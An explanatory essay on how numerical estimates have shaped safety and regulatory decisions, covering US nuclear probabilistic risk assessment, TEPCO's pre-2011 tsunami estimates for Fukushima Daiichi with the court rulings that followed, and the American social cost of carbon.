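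The owner expects the two diesels to spend a combined 20 more days a year out of service under the new limit, which is 20/365, or about 5.5 per cent of the year. Losing a diesel doubles the risk, so the increase is 5.5 per cent of 3 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which falls in the middle band. The plant's total, about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, is well below one in 10,000, so the request is eligible. With only 10 extra days, the increase would be 0.8 × 10⁻⁶, in the lowest band. If losing a diesel multiplied the risk by ten instead of two, the increase would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the NRC would normally refuse the request.

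Eligibility does not guarantee approval, because a small increase in risk is only one of the guide's five principles. The change must also comply with the regulations (unless the owner is asking for an exemption), respect defence in depth, keep enough safety margin, and come with a plan for monitoring what happens afterwards. An NRC reviewer might accept the 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ figure and still ask what supplies power if the other diesel fails on day eight. The owner might then promise not to work on the backup pumps during an overhaul, or to postpone the overhaul when storms threaten the grid. A companion guide on outages also limits the risk from any single outage.

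Reactor owners used the procedure heavily. Lochbaum describes two early cases. In December 1999 the NRC let the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa test certain valves every ten years instead of every two, and in February 2000 it let San Onofre in California relax a maintenance check on the valves that protect its main steam lines. Such decisions are small and technical, but they come close to instrumental use in the strict sense, because the bands are set before the calculation and a sufficiently different result would put the request in a different band.

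### Filters after Fukushima

A harder test came after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, when a tsunami cut the power to the plant and three reactors melted down. The reactors had an early General Electric containment, the Mark I, which is small for the amount of steam and hydrogen a melting core gives off. During a meltdown, operators have to vent the containment or risk its failure, but venting also releases radioactive material. A filter on the vent pipe would trap most of that material. The United States had about thirty reactors with the Mark I or its successor, the Mark II.

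The NRC ordered reliable vents for these plants in March 2012. In November its staff recommended requiring filters as well. Under the agency's "backfit" rule, a new requirement for an existing plant must substantially increase safety and justify its cost, unless it is needed to protect the public adequately. The staff acknowledged that the benefits they could quantify were smaller than the cost.

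Invented round figures show why a filter can fail a cost-benefit test. Suppose a filter costs $20 million, a core melt has a probability of one in 50,000 per year, and the filter would avert $10 billion of harm if a melt occurred. The expected benefit is $200,000 a year, or $5 million over the reactor's remaining 25 years, which is a quarter of the cost. The filter would break even if melts were four times as frequent or the averted harm were $40 billion. After Fukushima, neither possibility looked absurd, though they were not the analysts' best estimates.

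The staff instead argued for filters on qualitative grounds. The containment is the last barrier, and in these plants it is weak once the core has melted. The probabilities were uncertain. Operators would also be less reluctant to open the vent in time if they knew it had a filter. Several European countries had already fitted filters without waiting for such a calculation to favour them.

In March 2013 the Commission, the presidential appointees who head the agency, declined to order filters. It required vents that would still work during a core melt, a cheaper step, and sent filtering back to the staff to consider as a possible rule. The staff then did a much fuller risk analysis and estimated that the cancer risk to neighbours was far below the safety goal even without filters. In August 2015 the Commission ended the rulemaking.

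The Commission's choice was consistent with the numbers and went against its staff's judgement. It is less certain that the numbers caused the choice, because the industry opposed filters and some commissioners were wary in principle of letting qualitative arguments outweigh a failed cost-benefit test. But if the quantified benefits had been twice the costs, the Commission would have found it very awkward to refuse to require filters. The choice of measure probably mattered as much as the estimate. Fukushima's radiation killed few people, if any, but forced whole towns to evacuate. The cost-benefit calculation put some value on that kind of loss, but the later analysis relied on the safety goals, which count only deaths.

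### Sister plants with different numbers

This all assumes that a plant's PRA is good enough to sort requests to within a factor of ten. Lochbaum argued in 2000 that it was not, and his best evidence came from plants that should have had nearly the same risk.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) owns both Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share a Westinghouse design. TVA calculated a core damage frequency of once in 26,525 years for Sequoyah and, at first, once in 3,030 years for Watts Bar, the newer plant. Lochbaum describes Watts Bar as 13 times more dangerous, but the frequencies he cites give a ratio of about nine. TVA later revised the Watts Bar figure to once in 12,500 years, about twice Sequoyah's frequency.

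Lochbaum pointed out that the first Watts Bar figure was three times the NRC's goal and the second was just inside it. He thought TVA had kept adjusting the analysis until it got the answer it wanted. The drop could also be innocent, since analysts often begin with pessimistic assumptions and refine the ones that most affect the result, and an owner may fix a real weakness in the meantime. But owners have much more reason to refine a high risk estimate than a low one. If they all stop once they get below the goal, the estimates will tend to be too low even if nobody cheats.

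His comparison of Callaway in Missouri with Wolf Creek in Kansas is more damaging for the method because it touches rankings.

Builders used the same blueprints and materials for the Callaway and Wolf Creek plants. In Callaway's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the most likely route to core damage was a burst pipe flooding Room 3101, which is full of electrical equipment. Wolf Creek has the same room, but in its PRA the same flood was ten times less likely to damage the core. A small pipe break ranked fifth at Callaway and eighteenth at Wolf Creek. The 1978 reviewers had trusted PRA to rank dangers even where its absolute values were doubtful. If the ranking depends on which analyst built the model, there is less reason to trust it than the reviewers thought.

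Lochbaum also checked one estimate against reported failures. Boiling-water reactors have a backup system that stops the chain reaction by injecting a neutron-absorbing liquid. The owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania estimated that this system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. If that were correct, the 35 American boiling-water reactors, at the rate they test the system, should together have reported one failure every 40 to 119 years. Lochbaum found three reports in under two years, one of them from Susquehanna. Another came from Big Rock Point in Michigan, where workers dismantling the plant found that the system had been useless for at least 13 years.

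That last case was a hidden defect, which PRAs handled poorly. Plants reported 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, while the models assumed sound designs. At a 1999 meeting, the NRC's chairman asked Ashok Thadani, her director of research, about this. Thadani called it "a recognized weakness" and said that probability is the wrong tool for design errors, which aren't random because a plant either has one or doesn't. That is a fair point, but an owner who doesn't know whether the plant has such an error still faces a risk from it.

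The estimated core damage frequency for Indian Point 3 in New York was 27 per cent higher than for the plant next door. Its owner blamed the different methods and called the two results basically similar, and 27 per cent is indeed a small difference for a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). In 1998 the NRC had neither written a standard for PRAs nor endorsed anyone else's, so a standard was an obvious remedy for the inconsistency between plants. Engineering societies published one in 2002. The NRC then endorsed it with conditions, and owners had outside experts review their models against it. This dealt with much of the arbitrary variation, such as owners defining "core damage" in different ways, but could do less about errors that analysts at every plant share.

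The operating record can't settle the matter. No American power reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island, over roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If the true frequency were one in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be 64 per cent. At the original Watts Bar figure, it would be about 23 per cent.

### Who gained from the numbers

Most of the owners' requests under Regulatory Guide 1.174 were for fewer tests, longer permitted outages or looser schedules. Lochbaum saw this as the industry cutting costs to survive in a deregulated electricity market. The average refuelling shutdown fell from 101 days in 1990 to about 51 in 1998, though better planning must account for part of the drop. In December 1998, the NRC's top staff official conceded that it might be very difficult to show that risk-informed changes to the rules would substantially increase protection.

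The NRC has also used PRA to add requirements. In the 1980s, based on operating experience and risk studies, it made plants prepare for a complete loss of alternating current and for a failure of the control rods to shut down the reactor, neither of which the original design rules covered. Dropping a useless test can also improve safety, since testing wears out equipment and someone may leave a valve in the wrong position.

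The rules favour owners even when everyone acts in good faith. The NRC must show that a new requirement would bring a substantial gain in safety that justifies its cost, whereas an owner who wants to relax an existing requirement need only show that the loss of safety is small. A low core damage frequency in a PRA helps the owner in both cases, because it leaves little risk for a new device to remove and plenty of room for risk to rise before it reaches the limit. The owner also builds the model. In 2000 few owners had sent the NRC their updated versions, so the public could see only the outdated ones from the early 1990s.

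### Part 53 and the executive order

By the late 2010s companies were designing reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt, which were poorly suited to rules written for water-cooled reactors. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing framework that would suit any reactor technology. The agency unveiled the result, called Part 53 after its place in the federal code, in March 2026. *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors* (Marshall and Camacho, 2026) described it as the first rewrite of the licensing rules in three decades. Applicants can still choose either of the two older routes instead.

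The safety goals nearly became law in this rule. White recounts that staff drafts from 2020 onwards would have required applicants, for the first time in the NRC's history, to prove that their plants met the two objectives. He objects that this would in effect have forced every applicant to do a detailed PRA. His organisation, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, and the industry's trade association both proposed more flexible frameworks to replace the two objectives. The staff kept the requirement in the draft they sent to the commissioners in March 2023, but the commissioners removed the requirement.

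The final rule is looser. eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires an applicant's analysis to include "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy objectives "acceptable to" the NRC, but gives no number. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) explained that the 1986 objectives are one acceptable approach and that applicants may propose others. It had a technical reason for this flexibility, since "core damage" may mean nothing in a reactor whose fuel is already molten. The NRC also held that no single requirement decides whether a plant is safe enough.

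Critics on opposite sides disliked the requirement's vagueness. The Union of Concerned Scientists told the NRC that such a subjective requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. Some commenters who wanted easier licensing complained that an applicant would struggle to develop a risk measure and get it approved within a single application, because the NRC had taken years to develop its own. The agency responded partly by promising guidance, and it released its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) for comment in August. Many applicants will probably use the old numbers, because the NRC has already said it will accept them.

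Work on Part 53 was well under way when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025. The order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, speed up licensing and focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". It also directed the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. Any estimate of cancers among a plant's neighbours depends heavily on that assumption. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the NRC proposed in July to keep the model, having reached the same conclusion in a review that ended in 2021.

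The broadest response to the order is a proposal that the agency announced in September 2026 (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). No final version had appeared by early December. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates that the proposal would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion before discounting. The proposal would use frequencies in two new ways.

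The first is to sort accidents. Guidance would set frequency thresholds that decide which events a plant must handle with its most reliable equipment and which it may treat more lightly. The NRC chose to count how often an initial event occurs, such as a pipe break, rather than how often a whole sequence of failures occurs, because computing sequences would usually require a full risk assessment. This saves applicants work but gives up some of the Reactor Safety Study's finding that the danger of an event depends on what fails after it.

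The second concerns changes to existing plants. An owner may already alter a plant without asking the NRC if the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or equipment failure. When the NRC wrote the current version of this rule in 1999, it did not let owners use PRA to show that the increase was minimal. The proposal would let them do so by showing that core damage and large early releases would become only very slightly more frequent. The NRC would need to have accepted the plant's PRA for an earlier purpose, the model would have to cover the change, and the owner would have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth. The rule's other tests would stay.

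This would give the core damage frequency more power than it has under Regulatory Guide 1.174, where a low number helps a request through NRC staff review. Under the proposal, a low number could let the owner make a change without that review beforehand, removing one chance to catch a mistake in the owner's model. Outside scrutiny is also narrowing elsewhere. In November 2026, the NRC announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on novel designs and the most safety-significant issues, partly so that the agency could meet the order's deadlines (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

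## The tsunami estimates for Fukushima Daiichi before 2011

While American plant owners were using core damage frequencies to get their licences changed, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was collecting estimates of the tsunamis that could reach its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Reactors 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above the local port's reference level, and the seawater pumps that cooled them stood at 4 metres. TEPCO originally designed the plant for a 3.1-metre wave. By 2008 it had a calculation showing that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but it had built no defences against a wave that high when the tsunami struck in March 2011.

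### Three earthquakes in 400 years

In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for setting a nuclear plant's design wave. An analyst takes the worst tsunami known to have hit the area, models the fault that caused it, varies the fault's details within reasonable limits and keeps the highest resulting wave. The society placed no wave source along the deep-sea trench off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded a tsunami starting. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011), the method gave a design wave of 5.4 to 5.7 metres, and the company raised pumps and made buildings more watertight.

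Five months later, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion took a different view of the same trench. Its long-term assessment of earthquakes off north-eastern Japan, *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について* (2002), included "tsunami earthquakes", in which the fault slips slowly, so people feel little shaking but the wave is large. Three had struck along 800 kilometres of the trench in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. That is one every 133 years, or about a 20 per cent chance in the next 30 years. Each rupture would be about 200 kilometres long, a quarter of that section, so any particular stretch should have one about every 530 years, a 6 per cent chance in 30 years. None of the three had started off Fukushima, but the plate boundary had the same structure all the way along, and the seismologists concluded that the next one could happen anywhere on it.

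By the usual statistics, three events are compatible with a true rate of anything from one in 50 years to one in 500. The location was even less certain. According to a later Tokyo High Court judgment, the Cabinet Office's disaster-prevention staff saw the assessment before publication and would have preferred to hold it back. They doubted that anyone should spend heavily on defences against earthquakes in places with no record of them. They settled for a warning in the preface that the probabilities contained errors. In March 2003 the Headquarters graded the reliability of its own work on a scale from A (high) to D (low). It gave the size of the expected earthquake an A, and its location and probability each a C ("somewhat low").

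### From earthquakes to waves

In August 2003 TEPCO hired a contractor to estimate the chance of tsunamis of different heights at Fukushima Daiichi, using a new technique. *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*, by Annaka, Satake and colleagues, described the technique as common for earthquakes but rare for tsunamis. Where experts disagree, the analyst adds a branch to a logic tree for each answer, gives each branch a weight and calculates the chance of every wave height along each path. One fork in the contractor's tree was whether tsunami earthquakes could occur anywhere along the trench or only where they had occurred before, and the contractor gave each answer a weight of 0.5.

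In July 2006, TEPCO engineers and colleagues at a sister company presented the method in a conference paper, *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*. They used a family of curves to show the uncertainty and pointed out that a tsunami could exceed any height a plant was designed for. According to a Reuters report in the Mail & Guardian, the paper found, on its most conservative assumptions, roughly a 10 per cent chance in 50 years of a wave testing or overrunning Fukushima Daiichi's defences.

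Converted to yearly frequencies, the estimates look like this:

| Event | Estimated frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Tsunami earthquake anywhere along the trench (2002) | 1 in 133 |
| Tsunami earthquake in a given 200 km stretch (2002) | 1 in 530 |
| Wave that tests or overruns the plant's defences, most conservative assumptions (2006) | About 1 in 475 |
| 10-metre wave at reactor 4 (2004) | Just under 1 in 100,000 |
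| 13-metre wave at reactor 6 (shown to management in 2008) | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 |

The figures don't contradict each other, since a wave of 6 metres is far more likely than one of 10. But people could quote the third row to raise alarm or the last two to justify waiting. The estimates in the last two rows were almost certainly too low. If a 10-metre wave had a yearly chance of one in 100,000, the chance of seeing one in 40 years of operation would be one in 2,500. The most likely reason for the low estimates is that the list left out a scenario. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's revised assessment, *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価（第二版）について* (2011), describes the 2011 earthquake as the largest ever observed in Japan, with a rupture that spread across several of the zones the seismologists had assessed separately in 2002.

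### The 15.7-metre wave

In September 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guide to earthquake design and added tsunamis. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told owners to check their existing plants against the new guide. TEPCO's civil engineers thought they would have to include the 2002 assessment in this check. A rough estimate in February 2008 gave a tsunami height of 7.7 metres or more. For the detailed estimate, a contractor took the fault model of the 1896 earthquake, moved it south to the trench off Fukushima and applied the engineering society's method. By April TEPCO had the result, which was 15.707 metres at the southern edge of the site.

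The figure's three decimal places are misleading, because it was the highest result from a range of assumed faults, at the worst spot on the site. In front of reactors 1 to 4 the calculated wave was 9.3 metres, too low to reach their buildings, but water coming round from the south would have stood 5.7 metres deep on the 10-metre-high ground. The figure was an estimate of how high the water could get if an earthquake like that of 1896 happened off Fukushima, and did not include the probability of such an earthquake.

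On 10 June 2008 the engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining this to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. The Tokyo High Court found that the figure surprised everyone who was hearing it for the first time. A wall alone would have to be about 10 metres high, on ground already 10 metres high, to keep the water out. With an offshore breakwater, a wall of about 3 metres might be enough. The lead engineer's main argument concerned passing the review, because seismologists who had worked on the 2002 assessment would also be examining TEPCO's safety check for NISA. He conceded that the assessment gave no clear grounds for placing such an earthquake off Fukushima, though scientists couldn't rule one out. Muto asked for more detail on the probabilities and on the permits a breakwater would need, but did not decide the main question.

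By early August he had a plan, which he reported to his superior, Ichiro Takekuro. TEPCO would ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 assessment and would do whatever construction the study called for, and the plant kept running in the meantime. In February 2009 TEPCO updated its design wave with the society's existing method and got a maximum height of 6.1 metres.

There was a case for the referral, since the society had written the standard method and had the specialists. But the society had already taken a side in the disagreement TEPCO was asking it to resolve, by deciding to put no wave source off Fukushima. TEPCO's response also varied with the size of the estimate. It made modest changes for 5.7 metres, and its engineers had listed waterproof pump motors and new pump housings as possible measures against 7.7 metres, but it sent the estimate that called for a sea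 wall out for further study.

TEPCO had a second warning, from research on a tsunami in 869. It ran calculations for that tsunami too and looked for sand deposits along the coast. It found none in the south of the prefecture and referred the matter to the same society. TEPCO discussed the 869 tsunami with NISA in 2009. It gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

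### Why no number forced a decision

Japanese law made the operator responsible for safety. A ministerial ordinance required protective measures wherever an "assumed" natural event, such as a flood or a tsunami, might endanger a reactor, and the minister could order repairs or a temporary shutdown if a plant did not comply. The 2006 guide required plants to withstand a tsunami that was extremely rare but still reasonable to assume during their lifetime. Neither the ordinance nor the guide defined how rare a tsunami that meant.

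Regulators applied these rules deterministically, so each earthquake source was either included in the calculation or left out. Including the Fukushima source raised the design wave from about 6 metres to 15.7. The contractor's logic tree instead assigned weights to the competing views. In a 2004 survey, seismologists had given an average weight of 0.6 to the view that tsunami earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench. Using 0.6 instead of 0.5 would have raised that branch's contribution to the risk by a fifth. Under the deterministic rules, the decision to build a very expensive wall depended entirely on a question that seismologists could not yet settle, which gave TEPCO a reason to wait for their answer.

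In 2006, a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission drafted numerical targets for core damage. The Tokyo High Court held that TEPCO's estimates of wave frequency could not simply be compared with those targets. A full tsunami risk assessment has three steps: estimating how often a wave of each height arrives, which equipment it disables, and whether the core then melts. TEPCO had done only the first, and the methods for the other two were still in development.

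The objection is correct, but the estimated tsunami frequency still limits the estimated frequency of core damage from tsunamis, because tsunamis cannot damage a core more often than they arrive. Even if every 10-metre wave had destroyed a reactor, TEPCO's 2004 figure would have implied such accidents a tenth as often as the American benchmark of one core damage accident in 10,000 years. A numerical decision rule would have made it harder to postpone an answer, but it might not have saved the plant, because with those inputs the answer could well have been that the plant was safe enough.

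### The Diet's investigation

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), which reported in July 2012. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly man-made disaster" that "could and should have been foreseen and prevented" (IBTimes UK, *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*). The commission concluded that all the causes had been foreseeable before March 2011, and that TEPCO had failed to take precautions and the regulators had gone along with it. *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal* (Mother Jones, 2012) quotes its finding that these organisations had either deliberately postponed safety measures or made decisions in their own interest instead of the public's.

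The Carnegie Endowment (2012) judged that the accident was preventable and that TEPCO's and NISA's methods for assessing tsunamis lagged behind international standards, partly because both had paid too little attention to evidence that very large tsunamis flooded the region about once every thousand years. TEPCO said its 2008 calculation was a voluntary trial that used severe assumptions and lacked a reasonable model of the wave's source, according to *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* in Nuclear Engineering International.

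### What the courts decided

Japanese judges have mostly sided with TEPCO's executives on that point. Public prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a citizens' review panel forced a trial. In 2016 court-appointed lawyers indicted Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, for negligence causing death and injury. The victims included 44 people, mostly hospital patients and care-home residents, who died after the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three men in September 2019, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died before the case ended, and the Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025) upheld the other two acquittals on 5 March.

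The prosecuting lawyers had to show that TEPCO's executives should have shut the plant down, because they did not argue that the company could have finished a sea wall in time. The courts therefore required a "realistic possibility" of a wave above 10 metres to justify a shutdown, and held that the 2002 assessment did not establish one. Their reasons were that the assessment lacked positive evidence for an earthquake off Fukushima, that its makers had graded its reliability low, and that neither nuclear regulators nor local governments had fully adopted it. The last reason is circular, because each body's failure to act on the estimate became evidence that the others need not have acted either.

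Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals but added his own opinion. He thought TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre result to the government promptly and had failed to do so for more than two years and ten months. He reasoned that if the government had then ordered protection against a wave that high, each reactor would have had to stop at its next inspection, at most 13 months later, and stay shut until the work was done, so all of them might have been shut down when the tsunami came. He acknowledged that it would take careful study to determine whether the government would have given that order.

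In a separate civil case brought by TEPCO shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives in July 2022 to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. It found that they "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety", as quoted in The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the order. It weighed the enormous harm of an accident against TEPCO's duty to supply electricity, about 23 per cent of which came from its two Fukushima plants, and held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the court did not consider the long-term predictions "pressing data" that called for immediate measures.

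This ruling is harder for TEPCO's critics to dismiss than the acquittals, since a civil claim requires less proof than a criminal conviction. The shareholders said they would appeal. In IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*, Hiroyuki Kawai, one of their lawyers, objected that predicting earthquakes and tsunamis is still impossible, so by the court's reasoning nobody could ever be liable for neglecting safety.

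Evacuees have also sued the state. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by three to one that the state was not liable, although high courts had found against it in three of the four cases, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. Courts have since decided such cases on causation. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that, whether or not the wave was foreseeable, nobody could show that an order from the minister would have prevented the accident (Ministry of Justice, *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*, 2024). The Supreme Court made that judgment and seven others final in January 2026 (MEXT, *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について*, 2026). The Osaka District Court reasoned in the same way on 2 September 2026, though it ordered TEPCO to pay some of the evacuees a total of about 90 million yen (张, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, 2026).

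### Japan's rules since the accident

The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA in September 2012, and in 2013 it issued standards that apply to existing plants as well as new ones. Owners must calculate a new design tsunami for each site, protect the plant against it and consult an estimate of how often a larger tsunami would occur. They must also use probabilistic risk assessment to identify the accidents for which they need backup equipment. TEPCO now has its own risk assessment model, which Souma, Imai and colleagues describe as a way to find a plant's weak points. The standards still don't set a tsunami frequency at which a plant must shut down.

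## The social cost of carbon in American rules

Japanese law never required TEPCO to weigh its tsunami estimates against the cost of a wall, but since the early 1980s successive American presidents have ordered agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of every major rule. To value a cut in carbon dioxide emissions, agencies usually use the social cost of carbon, the estimated money value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne. In 2010 American officials settled on a common value of about $21. By 2023 the figure was $190, and in January 2025 President Trump withdrew the common value for the second time.

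### From a tonne of gas to a sum of money

The $21 came from three integrated assessment models (IAMs), which link a physical process, here warming, to the economics of causing and preventing it. William Nordhaus of Yale built DICE, Richard Tol built FUND and Chris Hope of Cambridge built PAGE. To get a value from one, an analyst runs the model twice, the second time with some extra carbon dioxide in one year. The model computes how much of the gas stays in the air, how much warmer each later year becomes and how much the warming reduces income. The analyst converts each year's extra loss into today's money, adds these up and divides by the number of extra tonnes.

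The models differ most in how they treat damage. DICE uses a single equation for the whole world. FUND adds up separate estimates for each region and for categories such as farming, sea level, heating and cooling, and health. It also counts some gains from mild warming, so it tends to give the lowest values. PAGE draws its uncertain inputs at random thousands of times and includes a chance of a sudden, very large loss.

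A simplified calculation gives the yearly damage from one tonne of carbon dioxide. In the 2013 version of DICE, the percentage of world output lost to warming is roughly 0.27 times the square of the temperature rise in degrees Celsius, or 1.1 per cent at 2 degrees and 2.4 per cent at 3. At 2 degrees, losses rise at a rate of about 1.1 per cent of output per further degree, or $1.1 trillion a year in a world economy of $100 trillion. One tonne of carbon dioxide warms the world by a little under half a trillionth of a degree, so it does about 50 cents of damage a year.

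Much of that warming lasts for centuries, and the damage grows as the economy does. Suppose it grows by 1 per cent a year indefinitely. The total in today's money is then 50 cents divided by the gap between the discount rate and 1 per cent. (The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future costs and benefits.)

| Discount rate | Value today of $100 of damage in 100 years | Value today of the tonne's damage |
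|---|---|---|
| 7% | $0.12 | $8 |
| 5% | $0.76 | $12.50 |
| 3% | $5.20 | $25 |
| 2% | $13.80 | $50 |

The physics and the damage are the same in every row, but the last value is six times the first. Scientists cannot settle which row is right, because the choice of discount rate depends partly on ethics. People who favour a high rate point out that money invested today would grow and that our descendants will probably be richer than we are. Others favour a low rate because they doubt that a death or a flooded city matters less if it happens in 2150.

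### From zero to $190

Before 2008, agencies generally left climate damage out of their calculations, which amounted to valuing it at zero. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration did so when it set fuel-economy standards for light trucks, arguing that the published estimates varied too widely. States and environmental groups sued, and a federal appeals court held in a ruling finalised in 2008 that the value might be uncertain but was "certainly not zero".

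Agencies then chose their own values. *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (Hahn and Ritz, 2014) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once used central estimates of $68 and $40 a tonne, while the Department of Energy once used $33 and in several other rules gave a range from zero to $20. The Obama administration set up an interagency working group to make the values consistent. In 2010 the group ran all three models at several discount rates. Its central value, at a 3 per cent rate, was $21 for a tonne emitted that year, within a range of about $5 to $65.

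In 2017 President Trump disbanded the group. EPA kept similar models but counted only damage within the United States and applied discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. In a 2019 rule on power plants, its values were $8 a tonne at the lower rate and $1 at the higher (Congressional Research Service, *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, 2025). President Biden restored the group in 2021, and in 2023 EPA published new estimates with discount rates between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent. The commonly quoted figure of $190 from these estimates is for a tonne emitted in 2020, at a rate of 2 per cent.

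The $21 and $190 figures differ in emission year, price level and discount rate, so the ninefold rise does not reflect changes in the science alone. For a tonne emitted in 2030, at a 2.5 per cent discount rate, the Congressional Research Service gives $50 in the 2010 estimates (about $60 in 2020 dollars), $89 in 2021 and $140 in 2023. On this comparable basis, the value a little more than doubled. Lowering the discount rate from 2.5 to 1.5 per cent made at least as much difference, raising the 2023 estimate from $140 to $380.

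### Pindyck's objection

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) that integrated assessment models (IAMs) were "close to useless" for analysing policy. He objected to modellers' freedom to choose a discount rate, but he objected most to the damage function, the equation that converts warming into lost income. In his view, modellers had made these equations up, with neither theory nor data behind them. Nobody has observed a modern economy in a world 4 degrees warmer, so there are no data to test the equations at that level of warming.

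In DICE, damage rises with the square of warming, so 6 degrees of warming would cause a loss of about 10 per cent of world output. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, proposed another curve that gives almost the same loss at 2.5 degrees but a loss of half of world output at 6. Nothing observed so far shows which curve is more accurate, and most of the expected damage may come from the small chance of extreme warming.

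Economists who defended the models replied that an agency cannot avoid putting a value on carbon. If it approves a rule that costs $40 for each tonne saved and rejects one that costs $60, it has implied a value between the two, and a published model at least lets outsiders see where the number came from. (In 2009, Britain began to value carbon by the cost of meeting its emissions targets rather than by estimated damage.) They also argued that the evidence had improved. For its 2023 estimates, EPA replaced DICE, FUND and PAGE with newer damage models, some of which draw on measured effects of heat on deaths, crops and energy use.

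This second reply answers the complaint that the equations had no data behind them. It answers much less of the complaint about extremes, because the new studies also have to extrapolate from weather people have already experienced. Pindyck never concluded that the right value was zero. He later surveyed experts on the chance of very large losses and calculated a value of $200 a tonne or more from their answers, or $80 to $100 when he kept only the more confident experts and dropped outlying answers. Even the lower figures were above the official value at the time.

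### Fifty-three analyses

Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations and served on the working group, said that the official values had "played a role in many rulemakings". To find out what that role was, Hahn and Ritz searched for every major federal rule between May 2008 and April 2013 that mentioned the social cost of carbon and gave usable figures. They found 36 rules and took 53 benefit-cost analyses from them. More than half concerned the energy efficiency of products such as dishwashers and electric motors, and most of the others limited pollution from large plants.

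They then recalculated each result without the value of carbon, and this didn't change whether the benefits exceeded the costs in any of the 53 analyses. The benefits exceeded the costs in 50 of them. In the other three, which covered pollution from boilers and power plants, the costs exceeded the benefits, and EPA seems to have gone ahead because the law required a standard.

The carbon benefits averaged about 14 per cent of a rule's net benefits, and in one case reached 70 per cent. The rules passed without them because their other benefits, such as cleaner air or lower fuel and electricity bills, were large. Even the three rules written expressly to limit greenhouse gases, all of them for vehicles, passed on fuel savings alone.

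That result depends on how one counts fuel savings. Drivers can buy efficient cars without a rule if they want them. Those who don't may care more about other features, such as size or acceleration, and an efficiency rule makes them give up some of those. When Hahn and Ritz left fuel savings out entirely, which they considered extreme, the social cost of carbon determined the outcome in one of the seven relevant analyses, the one for standards on cars sold from 2017 to 2025.

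### One decision in eight

Counting the social cost of carbon could make a rule stricter even if the rule would pass a cost-benefit test either way. For 43 policies, Hahn and Ritz could compare the agency's chosen option with at least one rejected option. Counting carbon changed the ranking of at least two options in 20 of these policies, and in 12 it changed which option scored best.

They roughly estimated how often this affected the decision. Regulators chose the best-scoring option in 25 of the 43 cases, or 58 per cent. The average policy had 4.7 options, so if regulators were equally likely to choose any of the other 3.7, each had about an 11 per cent chance. Scoring best therefore raised an option's chance of being chosen by 47 percentage points. Including the social cost of carbon changed which option scored best in 12 of the 43 cases, or 28 per cent. Multiplying 47 per cent by 28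 per cent gives 13 per cent, or about one decision in eight.

Hahn and Ritz call the estimate crude, and it is probably too high. It implies that the social cost of carbon changed between five and six of the 43 decisions. But in the 12 cases where including it produced a new winner, regulators chose that winner only six times, so the estimate attributes nearly all six choices to the social cost of carbon. Using the 50 per cent success rate from those 12 cases instead of the overall 58 per cent lowers the estimate to 11 per cent.

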